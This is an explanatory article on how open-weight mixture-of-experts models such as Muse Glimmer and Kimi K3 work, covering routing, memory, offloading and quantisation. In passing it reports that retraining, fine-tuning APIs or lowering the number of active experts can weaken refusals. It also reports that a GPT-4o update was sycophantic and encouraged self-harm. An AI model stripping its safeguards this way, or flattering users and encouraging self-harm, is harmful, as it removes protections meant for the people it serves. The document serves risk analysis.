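# How open-weight mixture-of-experts models are compressed and modified after release

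## What a released model consists of and what others can change

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model does. The developer publishes them as a set of files, usually on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Other people can then shrink the model, cut parts out of it, train it further or combine it with another model. They can put the result, called a derivative model, online for others to download and change again.

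Most of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks but uses only a few at a time. Digital Trends reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at any moment. Because the small networks are separate, people can compress or delete them individually. Some changes therefore take fewer resources and are more precise than they would be in a model that isn't divided this way.

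Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is a simpler example. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses every weight to process every piece of text. It has about 30 billion weights and, after compression, fits on a single consumer graphics card. Meta also published its dimensions in enough detail for anyone to check the arithmetic.

### Weights, tokens and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed list. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed release, Muse Glimmer's list has 202,048 entries. Of these, 200,000 are for ordinary text and 2,048 are for special purposes such as marking the end of a turn in a conversation. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the list comes next. The software picks one of these tokens,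 adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again.

Muse Glimmer first turns each token into a row of 6,656 numbers, then passes that row through 52 layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of network as layers of connected nodes, and a weight as the strength of one connection. The weights are stored on disk as large tables of numbers, and running the model consists mostly of multiplying rows by these tables.

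Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer first applies attention, which compares a token's row with the rows of the tokens before it and mixes in information from those that match. In "the bank raised its rates", attention can add information from "bank" to the row for "rates". The layer then applies a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In Muse Glimmer, this network expands a token's 6,656 numbers to 19,968, applies a simple function to them and shrinks the result back to 6,656.

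Most of the weights are in the feed-forward networks. The type Meta chose uses three tables of 6,656 by 19,968 numbers in each layer, or about 400 million weights. The 52 layers together have 20.7 billion, roughly three quarters of the weights in the part of the model that handles text. A mixture of experts replaces this one big feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called "experts", so anyone who wants to shrink such a model starts with the experts.

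### Pretraining and post-training

A new model begins with random weights. In pretraining, the training software feeds it text and adjusts each weight slightly to make the true next token more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not yet work well as an assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions.

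Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers use far less data than in pretraining and choose it more carefully. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score answers the model produces and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model's refusal of harmful requests comes mostly from post-training. Meta says it used both methods for Muse Glimmer, first training it on curated examples of correct safety behaviour, then using a reward signal that penalises violations of its policy and rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests.

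The stages are less distinct in practice. According to Meta's announcement, carried by IT-Online, Meta pretrained Muse Glimmer to reproduce the outputs of Muse Spark, a larger model that it keeps closed. Next came a middle stage with longer documents and more examples of multi-step tasks, followed by post-training.

The files contain no separate safety component. The same weights produce refusals, French grammar and working code, and no label shows which weights matter for which. Any change to the weights can therefore change the refusals too, whether or not anyone intended it. A model that declines to explain something may well still have the knowledge. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out by filtering the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues find that this has worked better for whole scientific domains than for behaviors such as refusing.

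### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Most people use AI models through a website or an API (an interface for programs), while the weights stay on a company's servers. The company can filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and replace or withdraw the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way. OpenAI can remove the files from its own page, but not the copies others have downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published at release, warns that attackers could retrain the models to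 bypass refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

Safety updates have the same problem as withdrawals, because nobody can ensure that they reach every existing copy of a model, as the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that a fix spreads only as far as downstream developers choose to adopt it. It calls release one-directional, since a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

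Developers can release filters with the weights, but using them is optional. Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters on the prompts and responses, and strongly recommends that others also run it inside a larger system with guardrails. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a laptop has the model without the filters, so the results of tests that included the filters do not apply.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, with several arrangements between a model that never leaves its company and a full release of weights, data and code. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. Researchers have used this access to undo safeguards, but the company can still inspect the training data and end the service. A cloud provider that hosts an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can also filter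 and log what its customers do, but a customer who dislikes this can switch providers or rent hardware to run the model themselves.

A model's size also limits who can run and change it. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That is plausible for a model as published, but compression makes the model smaller, so the argument holds only if the smallest version that still works is also too demanding for other actors.

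The loss of control also makes open weights useful. A hospital can keep patient data on its own premises, and a researcher can study a model's internals, which an API does not expose. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier.

### Open weights, open source and licences

Companies and journalists often call these models open source. Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* rightly puts the phrase in quotation marks. A programmer needs the source code to rebuild and change ordinary software. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training data and training code, and most releases include neither. Tse and colleagues therefore prefer "open-weight" for most published frontier models, and treat openness as a matter of degree, depending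 on which components a developer releases and on what terms.

Muse Glimmer's card describes the training data in one sentence, as public sources, third-party data, and information from Meta's own products and services. Moonshot has also withheld the complete training data for Kimi K3 and parts of the training process. People who modify these models can change the weights, but if a change damages the model's refusals, they cannot simply rerun the developer's safety training, because they do not have it.

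The licence determines what others may legally do with a released model. Muse Glimmer and the gpt-oss models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the work. Its main conditions are that people who redistribute the work include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. It does not require anyone to test a changed version. OpenAI added a usage policy to the gpt-oss release.

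Other licences are more restrictive. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed Apache 2.0 as an improvement on the terms of Llama, Meta's earlier family of models. Llama 3's licence, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence. All of these licences are legal terms, and nothing in the released files enforces them.

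### Four kinds of change

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which introduces some rounding error. Pruning deletes parts of the network, and merging replaces several parts with one combined part. Retraining, also called fine-tuning, continues the training on new examples. A user can also change how the software runs the model without changing the weights, for instance by rewriting the system prompt, removing a filter or keeping some of the weights on disk.

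Tools for much of this come with the model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that one data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory is enough to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the originals fixed. Retraining all the weights takes eight. Quantising takes less effort still. Hugging Face wrote instructions for Muse Glimmer itself, working as an agent, to search Hugging Face's site for a compressed copy of its own weights, make one if there is none, and start it up.

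Changes to how a model runs can affect its speed considerably. Meta supplies a small companion network that proposes several tokens at once for the main model to check. With it, Meta measured a rise from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens a second on one high-end consumer graphics card. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (a separate page with the same title as Meta's), bartowski, a Hugging Face user who publishes compressed models, reported that the model ran slower with the companion network every time. The two probably used different software settings, and speed figures from one set-up are hard to apply to another.

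### How much memory the weights take

The size of a model follows from one sum:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish a model's weights, also called parameters, at 16 bits each, which is full precision for Muse Glimmer. Since a byte has eight bits, a model with 30 billion parameters then needs 30 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or 60 GB. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 15 GB.

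The published figures for Muse Glimmer are close to this but not identical. Meta's card gives 64 GB as the target hardware for full precision, which includes some memory beyond what the model itself occupies. Digital Trends, in its article, reported 64 GB as the memory the model would take up. The announcement text says "over 55GB", which leaves out a separate image encoder. The encoder has about 1.8 billion of the 29.6 billion parameters, and the remaining 27.8 billion take up 55.6 GB.

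The table allows a closer check by listing real files for the text part. Meta published the two 4-bit files, and bartowski made the others. The last column shows how many bits each weight actually takes up, calculated from the file size.

| Text part of Muse Glimmer | Size by the sum | Size of the file | Actual bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 55.6 GB | 55.73 GB | 16.0 |
| 8-bit | 27.8 GB | 29.61 GB | 8.5 |
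| 4-bit, larger build | 13.9 GB | 19.7 GB | 5.7 |
| 4-bit, smaller build | 13.9 GB | 16.8 GB | 4.8 |
| 2-bit, smallest build | 7.0 GB | 8.92 GB | 2.6 |

The calculation is almost exact at 16 bits. At lower precision, the files are larger than predicted because the compressed formats also store numbers needed to undo the rounding and often keep the more sensitive tables at higher precision. "4-bit" therefore describes a group of formats more than an exact size, and Meta's two 4-bit builds differ by almost 3 GB. Both still fit Meta's description of a language part under 20 GB.

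Running the model takes somewhat more memory than the size of its file, because the software also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. Image input also requires the encoder, which adds 1.4 GB in compressed form. Meta puts the total for the smaller build at about 17 GB for text alone and 19 GB with images, which fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. Meta also reports an average quality loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks for the smaller build and 0.2% for the larger. These are the developer's own figures, and they average accuracy scores, so they don't measure whether the compressed model still refuses what the original refused.

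The same calculation works for Kimi K3. Moonshot published its weights in a format that uses about 4 bits per weight, and 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 gives 1.4 trillion bytes, which matches the 1.4 TB that Digital Trends reported. That is more than 80 times the size of Meta's smaller file, even though K3 has already had most of the easy compression.

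## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and why memory is its main cost

Most of Kimi K3's size comes from the small feed-forward networks, called experts, in its mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, each MoE layer has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token. The next token may need any of the other 880, so the computer has to keep all 896 available.

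### One layer, step by step

An MoE layer begins with attention, like any other transformer layer. The experts come afterwards, and a small network called the router decides which of them run. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, write the result as one formula:

y(x) = g_s(x) · f_s(x) + Σ w_i(x) · f_i(x), summed over the selected experts

Here x is the row of numbers that represents the token, f_i(x) is the output of expert i, and y(x) is the combined output. The first term belongs to a shared expert, which some models have and others lack. The software works through the formula in five steps:

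1. The router multiplies x by a small table, which gives one score for each expert.
2. A function, usually softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. The software selects the k experts with the highest scores. The developer fixes k before training, and in Kimi K3 it is 16.
4. Each selected expert processes x, and the software multiplies its output by w_i, the expert's gate weight.
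5. The software adds these results together, along with the output of any shared expert.

The router calculates new gate weights for every token in every layer, unlike the weights stored in the model's files, which stay fixed once training ends.

A shared expert processes every token, regardless of the router's scores. Six of the nine models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested have one or two shared experts. The multiplier g_s sets how much the shared expert contributes. Qwen1.5-MoE, an early MoE model from the Chinese company Alibaba, calculates g_s separately for each token, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite always sets it to 1.

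Models also calculate the gate weights in different ways. Some use the softmax values of the selected experts as they are. These add up to less than 1 because the softmax also assigns values to the experts that weren't selected. Four of the nine models renormalise, which means they divide each selected value by the sum of the selected values so that the results add up to 1. One of the four, Moonlight, then multiplies the results by a constant, so its gate weights add up to 2.446.

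### An example with four experts

Suppose k is 2 and a layer has four experts, A to D, with router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37. It then divides each number by their total, 11.48, to get 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

The layer runs experts A and B, whose gate weights are 0.64 and 0.24, or 0.88 in total. If the layer renormalises them, it divides each weight by 0.88, giving 0.73 and 0.27.

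A user can stop one of these experts from running by lowering k to 1, so that only A runs, or by deleting the expert from the model, so that the next-best expert runs in its place. The table gives the gate weights in each case.

| Change to the layer | Experts that run | Renormalised | Not renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.64 and 0.24 |
| k lowered to 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.64 |
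| B deleted | A and C | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.84 and 0.11 |
| A deleted | B and C | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.67 and 0.24 |

Lowering k in a model that renormalises moves B's share to A and keeps the total at 1. In a model that doesn't renormalise, the total falls from 0.88 to 0.64, so the selected experts contribute less to the layer's output than they did during training.

Deleting A is the bigger change, because A supplied almost three quarters of the mix and B, which the router had ranked second, now takes its place. The renormalised gate weights don't reflect this. They are still 0.73 and 0.27, because B's score is ahead of C's by the same margin as A's was ahead of B's.

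Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note that lowering k is a one-line change in vLLM and llama.cpp, two widely used programs for running models. They also found that it can weaken refusals, which a later section covers.

### From a few large experts to hundreds of small ones

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the modern form of this layer in 2017. Google's Switch Transformer, published in 2021, simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. Mistral AI then made MoE layers popular among open-weight models with its Mixtral series, in which each layer has eight large experts and uses two for each token. In 2024 DeepSeek proposed DeepSeekMoE, which divides the experts into many smaller ones and adds shared experts that process every token. Many developers have since followed this design. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, names DeepSeekMoE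 as the pattern for the family's two MoE versions.

*MoRE* (2026), a paper on routing among very many experts, lists dimensions that show how experts have become smaller and more numerous. Mixtral 8x22B, from 2024, has eight experts in each layer. If each expert has three tables, like the feed-forward network in Muse Glimmer, it contains 3 × 6,144 × 16,384, or about 302 million, weights. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has 384 experts per layer and selects eight. By the same calculation, each contains 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, weights.

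With smaller experts, the router has far more combinations to choose from. There are 28 ways to pick two experts out of eight, and about 11 quadrillion ways to pick eight out of 384. The router remains small. In Kimi K2 it has one row of 7,168 numbers for each expert, or 2.8 million weights per layer, far fewer than a single expert has.

Developers can also add experts without adding much computation. A.X K2, a model from the South Korean government's programme for domestic AI, has 256 experts in each layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), both models use 33 billion weights for each token.

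Training so many experts is difficult because a router that starts out sending more tokens to a few experts gives them more training, which leads it to send them even more tokens, and the others learn little. Developers therefore push the router to spread tokens across the experts. In its Chinese release announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot AI credits the stability of K3's training to a technique called Quantile Balancing and a change to the function inside the experts.

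### Total and active parameters

An MoE model has two sizes because only some of its experts run for each token. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. Developers often put both numbers in the model's name. K2-Horizon 375B-A23B has 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones, and the smaller model in the same family, 36B-A4B, has 36 billion and 4 billion.

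The table's figures for Kimi K3 and A.X K2 come from their developers. The figures for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, come from a Digital Trends article that doesn't give the number of experts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues counted from the model's files the parameters of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts per MoE layer | Selected | Shared |
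|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | 8 | 2 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 20.9 billion | 4.2 billion | 20% | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 8 | – |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | 2 |

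Kimi K3 selects only 1.8% of its experts for each token but uses 3.7% of its weights. The dimensions on Moonshot's card explain most of the difference. K3 halves each token's row to 3,584 numbers before the experts process it, and each expert converts that to 3,072 numbers internally. Each expert's three tables hold about 33 million weights in total. Across 896 experts in each of 92 MoE layers, that comes to 2.72 trillion weights, or 97% of the model.

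The 16 routed experts selected in each of the 92 layers have about 49 billion weights in total. The remaining 55 billion or so active weights are in parts that run for every token, such as attention and the shared experts. Halving everything except the routed experts would shrink the whole model by less than 2%, so any large saving has to come from the routed experts.

### Why one user's speed depends on memory

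A program cannot load only the experts it will need, because the router in each layer selects experts only when a token reaches that layer, and selects again for the next token. An answer of 1,000 tokens from K3 involves almost 1.5 million selections from a total of 82,432 experts. The simplest solution is to keep all the experts in fast memory, so the memory requirement depends on the total number of parameters.

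Speed depends mostly on the active parameters. To produce one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory and do a small amount of arithmetic with each. For a single user, the arithmetic finishes quickly and the processor waits for the next weights to arrive. The maximum speed is therefore:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. The Mac Studio with Apple's M5 Ultra chip, the computer for which Meta optimised Muse Spark Open, has a bandwidth of 1.2 TB a second. At 8 bits per weight, the model's 42 billion active parameters take up 42 GB, which the computer must read for every token, so it can produce at most about 29 tokens a second (1,200 ÷ 42). A dense model with the same 816 billion total parameters would require reading 816 GB per token, which limits it to at most 1.5 tokens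 a second. Storing the weights at 4 bits would double both limits, so quantisation can make a model faster as well as smaller.

The 8-bit version is too big for one of these computers. In Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), Meta explains that each machine has up to 512 GB of memory and that two can hold the whole model. The limit of 29 tokens a second assumes that each machine holds half the layers and they run one after the other. If every layer were split between the machines and both read at the same time, the limit could approach twice that, though exchanging results would reduce the gain.

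Apple's tests support the link between bandwidth and speed. 9to5Mac's *Apple shows how much faster the M5 runs local LLMs* (2025) reports that Apple compared two laptop chips, the M4 and the M5, on several open models. The M5 has 28% more bandwidth (153 GB a second against 120) and generated tokens 19–27% faster, so speed rose almost in proportion to bandwidth.

The calculation gives a ceiling, and actual speeds are often well below it. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* confirms the 1.2 TB a second but warns that measured performance can differ greatly from the specifications. Speeds can exceed the ceiling if the model checks several proposed tokens in one pass, as Muse Glimmer does with its companion network. This helps an MoE model less than a dense one, because the proposed tokens may be routed to different experts and the processor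 then has to read all of them.

The program has all of the prompt's tokens from the start, unlike the answer's, so it can process many of them together, reading each weight once and using it many times. Apple found that the wait for the first token depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate.

### Many users at once

A company that hosts a model generates tokens for many users in one batch. In a dense model, the processor reads the weights once for the whole batch. In an MoE model, each user's token selects its own experts, so the processor has to read every expert selected by at least one token.

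If the router chose experts evenly and independently, the expected number of different experts read in each layer would be E × (1 − (1 − k/E)^B), where E is the number of experts and B the number of users. For Kimi K3 this gives 16 experts for one user, about 120 for eight users, 393 for 32 and 807 for 128. Real routers choose less evenly, so the actual numbers will be somewhat lower. A batch of 128 users needs nearly all the experts, but each user's share of the reading falls from 16 experts to about six.

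Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured the effect on a workstation graphics card by running about two thirds of the usual number of experts. With eight users in a batch, the six models they timed generated tokens 15–28% faster. With 128 users, four of the six gained at most 5%, because the batch as a whole still used almost every expert. They also counted how many expert weights the card read at each step. On the three models they examined in detail, these counts predicted the time saved to within 2.4 percentage points.

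MoE models therefore work well in two different settings. A large host can afford memory for all the experts and divides the cost among many users. A person running the model alone needs only a few experts at a time but still has to store the rest.

### Offloading: keeping experts in slower memory

A graphics card has its own memory, which is fast but small. A computer's main memory (RAM) is slower and usually larger, and a solid-state drive (SSD) is slower and larger still. Offloading means keeping some of the weights in RAM or on the SSD and fetching them when the model needs them. It suits MoE models because most of their weights are idle at any moment, whereas a dense model would have to fetch all its offloaded weights for every token.

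The parts of the model that always run usually go in the fastest memory. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* describes a hobbyist who ran Kimi K3 at home this way. He used a version compressed to 865 GB, compared with about 1.56 TB for Moonshot's own files. His two graphics cards have 48 GB between them, enough for the attention weights, the shared experts and the one dense layer. He kept the other experts in Optane, a discontinued Intel memory that is slower than RAM.

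Moving 414 GB of the files into RAM raised the model's speed from 2.20 to 3.11 tokens a second, an increase of 41%. The graphics cards and the model stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from faster access to the experts.

Strata, a free program by a developer called Niko1221, caches frequently used experts on the graphics card and keeps the complete set in RAM, according to Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026). It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with 125 billion parameters. Hackaday reports that the model has 24,576 experts and runs ten of them for each token. The ten are probably per layer, and 24,576 is probably the total across all layers, since 48 layers of 512 experts would give exactly that number.

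The model also has a lookup table of about 29 GB that stores information about short sequences of tokens. The program needs only a few entries at a time, so the table can stay on the SSD. IT之家's *12GB 显存显卡跑 125B Qwen3.8 模型* (2026) reports that Strata generated 94 tokens a second with a 2-bit version of the model and 53 with a 3-bit version, on a computer with a 12 GB consumer graphics card and 64 GB of RAM. Both speeds are fast enough for everyday use.

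### Reading experts straight from the SSD

Some programs run a model without keeping a complete copy of its weights in RAM. This approach builds on *LLM in a flash*, a 2023 paper by Apple researchers. Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, describes how the developer Dan Woods used the paper's techniques to run Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on a laptop with 48 GB of memory, although the model's compressed weights take up 120 GB.

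TweakTown's *The iPhone 17 Pro can run a 400B parameter Large Language Model* reports that Woods's first version generated 0.28 tokens a second and that he raised this to 5.74 after more than 90 experiments. Another developer adapted the program for a phone with 12 GB of memory, where it took almost 50 seconds to produce the first token and then generated 0.6 tokens a second.

*180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM* (Ziadé, November 2026), a post on Hugging Face's blog, describes a similar experiment. Ziadé used Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models, on a MacBook with an M5 chip and 32 GB of memory. Even at 2 bits per weight, the model's 180 billion parameters would take up 45 GB, so they could not all fit in memory. The program read experts directly from the SSD as the model selected them, and generated tokens at a speed within 6% of Strata's.

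The 180 billion parameters probably include the lookup table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The table has 51 billion parameters, according to IT之家, and adding the other 125 billion gives 176 billion. Far fewer than 180 billion are therefore in experts. The experiment is still useful evidence because it used a general-purpose library and came close to the speed of a program written specifically for this kind of model.

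Another program, edge0, tries to fetch experts before the router selects them. *edge0* (2026), a description on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains that the router in each layer chooses experts only when the token arrives, so a program that waits for this choice before reading from the SSD has to pause in every layer.

edge0 adds small prediction networks to most layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each. While the model processes one token, the network in each of these layers predicts which experts the following layer will need for the next token. The program can then load those experts while the model does other work. A cache holds the most recently used experts, and an adapter recovers some of the quality lost by compressing the model to 4 bits.

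The files take up about 23 GB on the SSD, but the developers report that active memory peaks at 2.9 GiB. They also report that prediction makes generation up to 59% faster, and that the gain grows with the size of the model, the number of experts selected and the delay in reading from the SSD.

### Where offloading breaks down

The main weakness of caching is the cache miss, when the model selects an expert that is not in fast memory. TweakTown gives the bandwidth of Woods's laptop as 400 GB a second for memory and 17.5 GB a second for the SSD, a ratio of about 23 to 1. If 90% of the weights a token needs are in memory and the program waits for the other 10%, the token takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 23 = 3.2 times as long as it would with everything in memory. With 99% in memory, it takes about 1.2 times as long. A cache therefore needs a hit rate close to 100%, and the hit rate depends on the text. A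 conversation that keeps to one kind of task will probably reuse more experts than one that switches between languages and subjects.

A large model run from a slow drive on a machine with little memory is barely usable. In *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a hobbyist describes running a model with 754 billion parameters from a drive that delivered 0.65 GB a second. Each token required about 10 GB of weights, which take at least 15 seconds to read. Each token actually took 22.69 seconds, so a 500-token answer would take more than three hours. The program used only 8.34 GB of the machine's 16 GB of memory, so memory was not the problem.

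Serving several people at once causes the same problem. By the estimate above, eight users of Kimi K3 would need around 120 different experts per layer instead of 16, and the cache would have to hold all of them to avoid misses. Larger batches benefit a hosting company that keeps every expert in fast memory, but they slow down a home computer that fetches experts from a drive.

Even for one user, the program has to read almost the whole model before it can begin answering a long prompt, because several thousand tokens together use nearly every expert in every layer. edge0 therefore mostly loads complete layers while it processes a prompt and fetches individual experts only during generation. The home-built machine for Kimi K3 processed prompts at 16.8 tokens a second in its faster configuration, so a 10,000-token prompt, roughly the length of a long report, would take about ten minutes. Strata,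 with a much smaller model and all its experts in RAM, processed between 1,620 and 2,650 tokens a second and would need about five seconds for the same prompt.

These limits affect the argument by Tse and colleagues that people with few resources mostly can't use the largest models. Offloading lets someone run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on a computer they may already own. It doesn't yet let them run the largest models fast enough for long tasks, which involve many long prompts. Fine-tuning is harder still, because training uses large batches of text and so needs nearly all the experts at once.

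### Separate blocks that work together

Offloading is possible because each expert is a separate block, with its own tables and number within its layer. Its output contributes only one term to the sum that the layer computes. A program can therefore find an expert's data in the files and move, compress, replace or delete it without changing any other expert's data. To delete an expert, the program removes its tables and the matching row in the router. This directly affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to that expert, whereas a cut to a dense model's feed-forward network directly affects every token, because the whole network runs for each one.

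The word "expert" is misleading because it suggests that each one covers a subject. When Mistral AI examined how the first Mixtral model routed different kinds of text, it found no obvious pattern by topic. The model sent papers on biology and philosophy to much the same experts, and its choice seemed to depend more on syntax, such as indentation in code. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry will therefore not usually find a chemistry expert to delete. Some behaviours, including refusal, do depend heavily on a few experts, as later sections explain.

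Training also adjusts the selected experts together so that the sum of their outputs is useful, and one expert may correct for what another adds. The next layer receives only this sum. Deleting an expert from layer 10 therefore slightly changes the numbers that reach the routers in layer 11 and beyond, and those routers may select different experts as a result.

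## Quantisation: storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every expert in the model but stores the weights less exactly. It needs no retraining, and publishers of compressed models usually offer several sizes. In its guide *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training open models, lists versions of one Alibaba model from 9.8 GB at 1 bit to 40.5 GB at 8 bits. These sizes exclude a lookup table that can stay on the SSD.

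### Blocks and scales

A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16. To make good use of those 16, the software divides each table of weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. It stores each weight as a small whole number and multiplies that number by its block's scale when the model runs.

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.02. Signed 4-bit numbers run from −8 to 7, and the largest weight (ignoring sign) is 0.50, so a simple choice of scale is 0.50 ÷ 7, or about 0.071. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number.

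| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.50 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | −0.020 |

The largest weight sets the scale, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole block. If the second weight were −5.00, the scale would be 0.71 and the other three weights would all become 0. With smaller blocks, fewer weights are affected, but there are more scales to store.

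*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the formats that llama.cpp uses in its GGUF files, the most common type of file for running models at home. The simplest 4-bit format, Q4_0, stores weights in blocks of 32. Each block uses 32 × 4 = 128 bits for the weights and another 16 for the scale, which makes 4.5 bits per weight. The same calculation for the 8-bit format gives 8.5 bits per weight, the figure for Muse Glimmer's 8-bit file in the first section.

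A second format, Q4_1, also stores an offset, which helps when most of a block's weights lie on one side of zero. The newer "K-quants" group small blocks into super-blocks of 256 weights and also compress the scales. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight, and the last letter stands for small, medium or large.

Removing one bit roughly doubles the distance between neighbouring storable values, which quadruples the average squared error. Below 2 bits, storing each weight separately no longer works. The IQ1_S format instead stores weights in groups of eight, using an 11-bit index into a table of 2,048 patterns for each group. Including the scales, this takes about 1.56 bits per weight.

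Smaller files usually make generation faster because the processor has less to read. Kurt ran Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model from Meta, on server processors without a graphics card. The smallest 3-bit version generated 9.9 tokens a second, against 2.8 at 16 bits. But the processor also has to convert the stored numbers back, and the 3-bit version processed prompts more slowly than the original, at 57 tokens a second against 80.

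The most compact formats take the most work to unpack. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Benazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 1-bit and 4-bit versions of an Alibaba model on a data-centre graphics card. With a long prompt, the 1-bit version used half as much memory but processed the prompt at 0.41 times the speed.

### Four ways to choose the rounding

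Plain rounding, as in the example above, minimises the error in each weight separately. It takes little longer than reading the file and writing it back out. However, the model multiplies each weight by an input, so an error in a weight has little effect on the output if that input is usually close to zero. The other common methods therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and record the inputs to each layer, also called activations.

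**GPTQ** minimises the error in a layer's output. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, write the goal as finding the quantised weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weights and X is its inputs on the calibration text. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time, then adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as possible. It calculates the adjustments from the matrix 2XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. This is the "second-order information" in descriptions of the method, because the matrix gives the curvature of the error.

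For example, suppose two weights are both 0.10, their inputs are always equal, and the scale is again 0.071. Plain rounding turns each weight into 0.071, so together they contribute 0.143 instead of 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.071 and adds the missing 0.029 to the second, making it 0.129, which rounds to 0.143. The total is now 0.214, much closer to 0.20, although the second weight is further from its true value than with plain rounding.

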